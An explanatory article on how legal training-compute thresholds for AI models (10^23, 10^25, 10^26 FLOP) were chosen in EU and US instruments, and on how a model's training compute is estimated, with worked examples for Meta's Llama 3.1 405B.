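# Setting Training-Compute Thresholds for AI Models and Counting the Models Above Them

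## What training compute is and why laws draw lines with it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers have increased it enormously since about 2010, and the models trained with the most compute have tended to be the most capable of their day. Lawmakers have therefore begun to set compute thresholds, which are numbers of operations above which a rule applies to a model or the company behind it. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, set a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations.

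### Operations and speed

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Floating-point is the format in which computers store decimal numbers, and Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Speed is measured in FLOP/s (operations per second), which describes a chip or a data centre, not a model. People often confuse the two units, and inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the amount and FLOPS for the speed, while *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses FLOPs for the amount.

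*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a developer would need some 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year, to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice, the developer would need two or three times as many, because chips in large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of their top speed, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, the research institute that keeps the most widely used database of AI models. The week-long and year-long runs would count the same towards a compute threshold, which depends only on the total FLOP.

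The American order set one threshold for the total compute used to train a model, at 10^26 operations, and another for the speed of computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the second threshold applied to clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second that also had very fast internal networks. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

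### Powers of ten

The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, a step called an order of magnitude, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. Because the notation makes large gaps look small, readers can easily forget that a threshold of 10^26 allows ten times as much training compute as one of 10^25.

Epoch AI has compute estimates for models going back to 1950, and they vary too widely to show clearly on an ordinary chart. If Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, were drawn one metre high, GPT-4 would be under five centimetres and GPT-3 well under a millimetre. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, would be about a nanometre. Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance. The last column below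 gives each model's position on that scale, which is the exponent in its compute estimate plus a fraction.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Place on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | Bell Laboratories | 1950 | 40 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.3 |
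| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.7 |

Each model in the last three rows is a little above one of the thresholds set in law. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, and Grok-3 between 4 and 5 × 10^26. These are estimates, and the one for GPT-4 is based on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run. For Grok-3, Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10^26 in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP and 3.5 × 10^26 in another table. The two figures differ by about a tenth of an order of magnitude, and both are clearly above 10^26. An error of that size matters only for a model close to a threshold.

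The scale of training compute is easier to grasp in dollars. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that a run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, but they acknowledge that their chip rental price is optimistic, and they exclude salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million, though Epoch AI warns that the underlying statements from xAI are often vague.

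Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning those trained with the most compute at a given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows tenfold roughly every 17 months.

### Stages of training, and inference

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. The parameters are useless before training. Training runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the next error smaller. Each piece of data takes a certain number of operations per parameter, so doubling either the parameters or the data, with the other unchanged, about doubles the total number of operations, or compute.

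Training happens in stages, and the first, pre-training, has traditionally used by far the most compute. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

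These later stages can use little compute and still change a model a great deal. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. The highest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. They also cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their figures date from 2024 and may be far off for a developer that now uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

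Experts and lawmakers disagree about whether a threshold should count the stages after pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance deals with that stage and because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would create too much paperwork for developers. The EU counts more than pre-training. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's copy, is one of the explanatory passages that come before the law's articles. It refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data.

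Inference is the use of a finished model after training. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer runs the model forward to produce an answer. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model gives many answers, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute for every unit of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them start from training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

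That omission matters because inference compute also affects what a model can do. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, get better results by using extra inference compute to work through a problem at length before they answer. Training and inference compute have therefore become partial substitutes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of both, but a regulator would then have to know how people will use a model as well as how its developer trained it.

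### Why compute stands in for capability

Laws use training compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. In experiments over several years, researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute, and they call these regularities scaling laws. More parameters let a model capture finer patterns and more data gives it more patterns to capture, so using compute to increase both improves its predictions. Models that predict better tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming.

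Epoch AI has tested how closely training compute is related to test scores. When developers disclose too little about a model, Epoch AI's researchers estimate its compute from its scores. They tried this method on models whose compute they already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close for a quantity that spans so many orders of magnitude. But the estimates were this close only after the researchers restricted the comparison to models of roughly similar efficiency. They did not try the method on reasoning models because they worried that the relationship would be different for those models.

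The links from loss to capability and from capability to risk are weaker. On a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things other than capability, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well hospitals, banks and power companies can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, still call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They were partly responding to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had argued earlier in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete.

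The proxy also weakens over time. Developers find more efficient algorithms each year, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. Scaling pre-training may also not remain the main way to improve models. In autumn 2024, headlines announced that it no longer brought worthwhile gains, and many people took the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5 the following February as confirmation, though Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that the race to scale up was not over. Heim and Koessler had allowed for a shift away from scaling pre-training and expected that any such shift would be gradual. If pre-training does come to matter less, a threshold based on it will become less informative.

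### Why legislators like it anyway

Training compute is useful to lawmakers because it is a single number available early. A developer cannot know how capable a model will be until it exists, and sometimes not until the public has used it for months. But a large training run needs thousands of chips and a budget, so the developer has to work out its size in advance. The AI Act relies on this. *Recital 112*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, notes that developers allocate compute up front and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will.

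Training compute is also hard to reduce without weakening the model, unless the company improves its methods. By contrast, a company can tune a model to do worse on a particular test without making it much less useful. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Other fields of law also use rough measures that are easy to apply. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, using audience size as a rough measure of potential harm.

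Training compute is somewhat less convenient to measure than claimed. Heim and Koessler call it simple and cheap to calculate, but they concede that no standard method exists. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that it is difficult to estimate for complex architectures. Outsiders such as cloud companies could in principle verify a developer's figure, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no jurisdiction has yet built an independent technical means of doing so, and regulators depend on what developers report.

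For these reasons, training compute should play only a limited role. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing developers' obligations on tests of the models themselves. Recital 111 of the AI Act similarly calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the Act lets a developer whose model exceeds the threshold argue that it should not be classified on that basis.

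### The level and the count

Anyone who wants to use such a filter has to choose a level and count the models above it, and each task depends on the other. The level depends on which models could cause the harm in question, but also on how many companies a regulator can supervise and how many harmless ones it is willing to burden. The count changes drastically with the level. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, written when the AI Act was new, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, illustrated this with training costs. He observed that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He took the lower figure to correspond to 10^25 FLOP and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

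The number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps growing, because frontier developers use more compute and cheaper chips help others follow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it carries a risk if more efficient algorithms have meanwhile made the models just below the new threshold more dangerous than their predecessors.

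A lower threshold covers more models and also makes them harder to count. The largest models are well known, and their developers announce them, but far below the frontier there are many models with little documentation. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them met the criteria for its main dataset of "notable" models, such as record results, wide use or many citations.

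## How the levels 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen

The three levels come from seven instruments, two of which, both American, are no longer in force. Executive Order 14110 appears twice in the table because it set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. "Inferred" marks a number that appears to have been borrowed from an earlier American one, judging by the dates and the fact that the two numbers match.

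| Level (FLOP) | Instrument | Date | Status in October 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | None in the clause |
| 10^26 | US AI Diffusion Framework (export rules) | January 2025 | Rescinded May 2025 | Follows the order (inferred) |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | September 2025 | In force | Follows the order (inferred) |
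| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 | Follows the order (inferred) |
| 10^26 | South Korea's enforcement decree on AI | January 2026 | In force | Follows the American number (inferred) |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | In force | To capture the most advanced models |
| 10^23 | US Executive Order 14110, biological models | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | None in the clause |
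| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI | July 2025 | In use, not binding | Typical compute for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data |

### 10^26: above every known model

President Biden's order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The drafters presumably included integer (whole-number) operations so that changing the number format could not exempt a training run. Heim and Koessler recommend similarly neutral wording to the EU, whose AI Act counts only floating-point operations. The difference hardly matters for now, because most training uses floating-point numbers.

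The clause gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Under the order, the number was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions for reporting.

Heim and Koessler think the order's 10^26 threshold was meant to capture future models. They quote no official saying so, which makes this an inference, but it fits the numbers well, since the threshold was above every existing model. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. As of July 2024, nine months after the order, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

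A threshold just above the largest existing model is defensible because nobody has tested a model that large, so its dangerous abilities are the hardest to predict. A government that learns of such a model early also has the most time to react, and very few companies can build one, so the regulator has few companies to supervise. But the threshold misses any existing model that turns out to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator who sets the threshold at 10^26 has to believe that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other later improvements. They add that a regulator could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for improvements not yet invented. Dividing 10^26 by ten gives 10^25, the EU's threshold.

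No model trained with 10^26 FLOP was known to exist in October 2023, so nobody could have had direct evidence that one was dangerous. The drafters extrapolated from the fact that larger models had so far been more capable, and set the threshold a little above existing models. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models, training compute would rise from GPT-4's level to 10^26 FLOP in about one year. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also have been above GPT-4, but by only about half a year of growth. 10^26 has no technical advantage over nearby values, but a whole power of ten is easier to write into an order.

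The Biden administration used the executive order's 10^26 threshold again in the AI Diffusion Framework, and legislators in California and New York and the government of South Korea adopted it later, so it remained in use after the order ended. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, xAI had already released Grok-3 and Grok 4, both clearly above 10^26. The threshold had originally been higher than any model's training compute, but it now separated the largest models from the rest, much as 10^25 had in Europe in 2023. Heim and Koessler had wondered in 2024 whether the United States would raise its threshold as frontier models used more compute, but the legislators in California and New York kept it at 10^26.

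### 10^25: just below GPT-4

The EU's choice is documented at greater length, although the decisive step is missing from the record. EU laws are finalised in "trilogues", closed negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, with the European Commission taking part. In June 2023, Parliament voted for obligations on all foundation models, then the usual name for large general-purpose models (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). After a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to a tiered system instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* The strictest duties would fall on the most powerful models, whose developers were mostly not European.

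France, Germany and Italy then objected because they wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*, attributes the French and German position to a fear that regulation would put their developers at a disadvantage. A meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

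Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, and the next day it sent the member states a compromise text, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The text had two automatic tests for systemic risk:

- A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was presumed to have "high-impact capabilities".
- A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU was presumed to have a significant impact on the market.

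The American order had made 10^26 public about four weeks earlier, and the drafters probably took the number from there.

The next version, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in a file dated 6 December, sets the level at 10^25. It adds the word "cumulative" before "amount of compute" and drops the automatic test based on business users, though business users remain one of the factors the Commission may weigh when it designates a model by individual decision. The drafters were in a hurry. They deleted the old point (b) of the article and moved the next point up, but didn't update its cross-reference to "points a) and b)", so the new point (b) refers partly to itself.

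Negotiators began at three o'clock that afternoon. They had settled the rules for general-purpose models by the time they suspended the session 22 hours later, Agence Europe reported. In *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), the think tank Open Future cited Euractiv's report that the threshold was 10^25.

The level fell by a factor of ten within about a week. Neither version of the article explains why, and Kutterer noted a month later that the Commission proposal that had guided the agreement was not public, so the reason can only be inferred.

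The most likely explanation starts from the definition of high-impact capabilities, which both versions describe as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A threshold of 10^26 was inconsistent with this definition, because GPT-4 was the obvious example of a most advanced model and would have fallen short by a factor of five. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the highest power of ten that GPT-4 exceeds, solves the problem. On this explanation, the level is based on GPT-4's training compute and a preference for round numbers, and nobody needed to show that GPT-4 was dangerous.

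Political pressure may also have lowered the threshold. A lower threshold is stricter, and Agence Europe's impression was that Parliament's approach had prevailed over that of the three governments. The governments' concern for French and German developers can hardly explain the drop, since it would have favored a higher threshold.

The EU's threshold seems designed to cover GPT-4, but GPT-4 would be an unreliable reference point, because a secondhand estimate puts its training compute at only about twice the threshold. If the true figure was less than half the estimate, GPT-4 would fall below the threshold.

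Very few other models were above 10^25 at the time. Hacker (2023), a German law professor commenting the day after the deal was struck, knew of only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, "and perhaps one or two other models". He thought the level was too high. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler could identify one model whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10^25, Inflection AI's Inflection-2. Estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that level, and Heim and Koessler allowed that a handful of others might be too.

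A recital in the 6 December text shows that the negotiators had dangers in mind, including easier development of chemical and biological weapons, help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves. But the text doesn't link any of these dangers to a number of operations or give any argument that they begin at 10^25. Heim and Koessler make a more modest case for a threshold at the 2024 frontier. Models of that size arguably showed warning signs of some dangerous capabilities, several developers had reported that their own models lacked those capabilities, and a government might reasonably want to check those reports. This justifies examining GPT-4 and similar models, but it is weaker than evidence that they could cause large-scale harm, and it would have supported a threshold of 8 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 equally well.

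The European Commission later explained in a set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that the threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models", which agrees with the reconstruction above. The Commission adds that training a model of this size costs an estimated tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies make such models. The cost estimate comes from a study that Epoch AI published in 2024, so the negotiators of December 2023 could not have used it in that form. It is also higher than Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $7 million. Cost affects who can train models above the threshold, but it has no direct bearing on whether those models are dangerous.

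In the same document, the European Commission writes that some models below the 10^25 threshold may also pose systemic risks, because of how many people they reach or because of scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission can designate such models individually, whatever their training compute.

### 10^23 for biological models

Executive Order 14110 set its other threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". These models learn from DNA or protein sequences roughly as language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new sequences, and the fear is that someone could use them to make a pathogen more dangerous.

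The order doesn't explain its choice of 10^23 for biological models either. The reason may be that a biological model spends all its training on one subject, whereas a general model also has to learn law, cookery and programming, so the biological model might become dangerously good at biology with far less compute. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, researchers had estimated that a single biological model exceeded 10^23. Both of the order's thresholds were therefore at or near the top of their fields, which suggests that the drafters set each one by taking the compute of the largest existing models and moving up to the next convenient number.

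Heim and Koessler would also ask whether more compute reliably makes models in a specialised field more capable, because otherwise a compute threshold for that field has nothing to do with risk. They would then ask how many organisations can reach the threshold. 10^23 looks problematic on this second question, because a well-funded university laboratory might be able to afford a training run of that size.

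The word "primarily" also left a gap. A general model could be trained on a large amount of biological data and still be subject only to the higher threshold, as long as biology made up less than half of its training data. It could therefore have used almost a thousand times as much compute as a specialized biological model before its developer had to report it.

The 10^23 level was the only one aimed at a particular field with a recognisable danger. That danger explains why biological models had their own threshold, but does little to explain why it was set at 10^23. The threshold lapsed with the rest of the order.

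### From 10^22 to 10^23 for general-purpose models

The Commission uses 10^23 to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and therefore whether the lighter duties on documentation and copyright apply. This threshold is unrelated to biology and has very little to do with danger. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but a developer cannot easily measure either property.

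The only number in the Act that helps determine whether a model is general is in Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, "should be considered" general. This wording also dates from the last days of the trilogue. The 6 December text proposed a softer version, under which such models "can display" generality. Neither version specifies how much data counts as large.

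In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP is general-purpose. The proposal appeared in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). Training compute reflects both parameters and data, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each. The office also considered test scores but found them too immature to be reliable, and it wanted a measure that small developers could check for themselves. It called compute an imperfect proxy but the best one available for legal certainty. It chose 10^22 FLOP because developers typically used about that much to train a model with a billion parameters.

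The evidence for the 10^22 FLOP figure was four unnamed models. The two language models closest to a billion parameters had used 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one below that figure and one above it. The other two, a larger language model and an image generator, had used considerably more.

In July the European Commission published the final version, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set the level at 10^23. The Commission also changed the list of reference models, which is now in Annex A.3.

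| Reference model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 | Included | Dropped |
| Language | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 | Included | Dropped |
| Language | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Included | Included |
| Image | 1 billion | about 10^23 | Included | Included |
| Language | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | – | Added |
| Language | 2.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | – | Added |
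| Language | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | – | Added |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | – | Added |
| Language | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | – | Added |
| Language | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | – | Added |

The European Commission explains the change in a footnote. Non-commercial developers, such as academic groups and research non-profits, had trained some of the earlier examples purely for research, and the Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The two models it removed had used the least compute and were the ones that had supported a level of 10^22. Every model left on the list had used at least 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

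This reasoning is partly circular, because the Commission chose its examples by asking which models the law ought to cover, and then used them to work out which models it does cover. The purpose of a training run has no effect on the range of tasks the model can perform, so a university's language model may be as versatile as a company's of the same size. But the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so commercial practice is a sensible guide to what is typical.

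The Commission's better argument concerns the amount of data. The 1.1-billion-parameter model that it dropped was trained on 3 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Two of the added models were trained on 36 trillion. If developers now routinely train small models on that much text, 3 trillion tokens may no longer be "a large amount of data" in the sense of Recital 98. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical "as of the time of writing", which ties the level to developers' practices in 2025, and those could change again.

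The table also shows that models with the recital's one billion parameters can differ widely in training compute. One language model of this size used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and another used over two hundred times as much. Some models meet only one of the two thresholds. The model with 3.8 billion parameters meets the recital's size threshold but falls below 10^23 FLOP. The one with 600 million is too small for the recital but exceeds 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on so much text.

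The Commission allows for such cases by calling the level an "indicative criterion" and accepting exceptions in both directions. It also considers the type of output. In April the presumption covered models that generate text or images, and in July the criterion became generating written or spoken language, or generating images or video from text. A chess program or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't qualify. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify at 10^24 FLOP either, even though it produces text, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The Commission's example of a language model below the threshold is one that was trained with 10^22 FLOP, the threshold proposed in April, and cannot perform a wide range of tasks.

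Industry pressure may have contributed to the increase, but not every industry group asked for one. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, answered "Yes" when asked in the consultation whether 10^22 was reasonable. In the same response, *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI rules*, it complained that developers do not always want to disclose their compute, which makes it hard for a bank that modifies someone else's model to know its own obligations.

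The 10^23 level has the most explicit evidence of all the levels: a list of models, a calculation for each, and a published reason for the revision. The evidence concerns how much compute developers usually use to train small models. It does not show that a model becomes general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP, and the same list would also have supported 7 × 10^22 or 2 × 10^23. The guidelines do not bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it would start from the words "significant generality", which the Act does not define numerically.

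## Estimating the training compute of a single model

Applying a compute threshold to a model requires an estimate of its training compute. The most reliable method is to multiply the model's size by the amount of training data. The next most reliable is to multiply the computing power of the chips by the length of the training run. Outsiders who don't have the information for either method can only infer compute from test scores, which is the least reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published enough information to try all three methods.

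### From parameters and data

For most language models, a single line is enough:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass then starts from the error in the prediction and calculates how much the parameter contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six. Some sources count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, and Epoch AI doubles their figures before entering them in its database.

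Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest model:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. A token counts each time the model trains on it. For example, the European Commission's guidelines describe a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens.

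The formula doesn't count the comparisons that language models make between each token and others in the same stretch of text, a step called attention. The compute this takes depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Meta did most of Llama's pre-training on stretches of 8,192 tokens. At that length, attention adds about 8 percent to the 6 operations per parameter, according to Epoch AI's layer-by-layer formulas. NVIDIA calculates 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one such stretch, about 9 percent more than the short formula gives. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that would bring Llama's total to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Attention's share grows with the length of the text, and at 131,072 tokens, which Meta used only in a later stage, attention would take more compute than everything the formula counts.

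Many recent models need a different correction because they are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model divides part of its network into sections, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The estimate should use only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The formula is still standard with this correction. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to more than ten open models.

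The factor of 6 doesn't apply to every kind of network. Some image networks use the same parameter at thousands of positions in a picture, so anyone estimating their training compute has to add up the operations layer by layer.

When a developer publishes both inputs for an ordinary language model, the compute estimate is usually accurate to within about 10 percent. Vague inputs cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions developers who say only that they used "trillions" of data points, which could mean two trillion or twenty trillion.

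### From chips and time

The second formula needs no information about the model itself:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum speed, in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The number of chips and the number of seconds are often given as one figure, in chip-hours.

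The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a short technical description that covers the whole model family, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. In the main configuration, with 16,384 chips, Meta measured a utilisation of 41 percent:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

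This is 19 percent more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula. Including attention in the formula removes about half the gap. Lost time probably explains some of the rest. Meta measured utilisation while the chips were training, but its chip-hours may also include time spent recovering from interruptions. Its paper lists more than 400 of these, most often caused by faulty chips. The chip-hours may also include later training stages.

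The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two results are not fully independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needs by the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. The first number comes from the model's architecture, so Meta's 41 percent already contains an estimate of the kind it is meant to check. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the chip-hours are right.

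Outsiders rarely have a measured utilisation, so they assume a value in the typical range of 30 to 50 percent. The top of that range gives an estimate 1.7 times as high as the bottom. A wrong guess about the number format can matter more. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so guessing the wrong one doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week. Its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they had used the chip's fast matrix units, and those two omissions alone make the estimate uncertain by a factor of four. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it can.

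It is also easy to pick the wrong number of hours. The 39.3 million chip-hours given in the text of Meta's model card is the total for three models, so using it for the 405B model alone would add 27 percent to the estimate.

Sometimes the only basis for an estimate is what the model cost to train. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI concluded that the run took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The range would be wide even if the budget were known exactly. $30 million buys 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at $3 an hour for an H100, 30 percent utilisation and 16-bit numbers, but five times as much at $2 an hour, 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers.

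### What the Commission asks of developers

Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines describes these two methods, which it calls the architecture-based and hardware-based approaches. Developers may use any method, as long as they judge the true figure to be within 30 percent of their reported estimate. The Commission expects them to document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty. It allows the margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete.

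Under the hardware-based approach, a developer that used several types of chip takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. Every operation counts equally whatever the number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers shortens the run but does not lower the total.

A developer with complete records can easily meet a margin of 30 percent, and the two results for Llama differ by less than that. But near a threshold, an error within the margin can determine whether a model is counted as above it. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error.

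The Commission offers the short formula only for "dense" language models, those without separate experts, and defines the parameter figure as the total. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to start from the more general rule in the same annex, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. A footnote to the short formula also seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, so that attention is negligible. For a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. Yet at this length attention would outweigh the rest of Llama's computation. The drafters probably meant the width of the model's layers, which is 16,384 for Llama, and not the number of parameters.

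The worked examples in Annex A.3 show how much a compute estimate can depend on the assumed utilisation. For an image generator that trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, the Commission assumes 50 percent, the top of the typical range, and estimates about 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, clearly below the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose.

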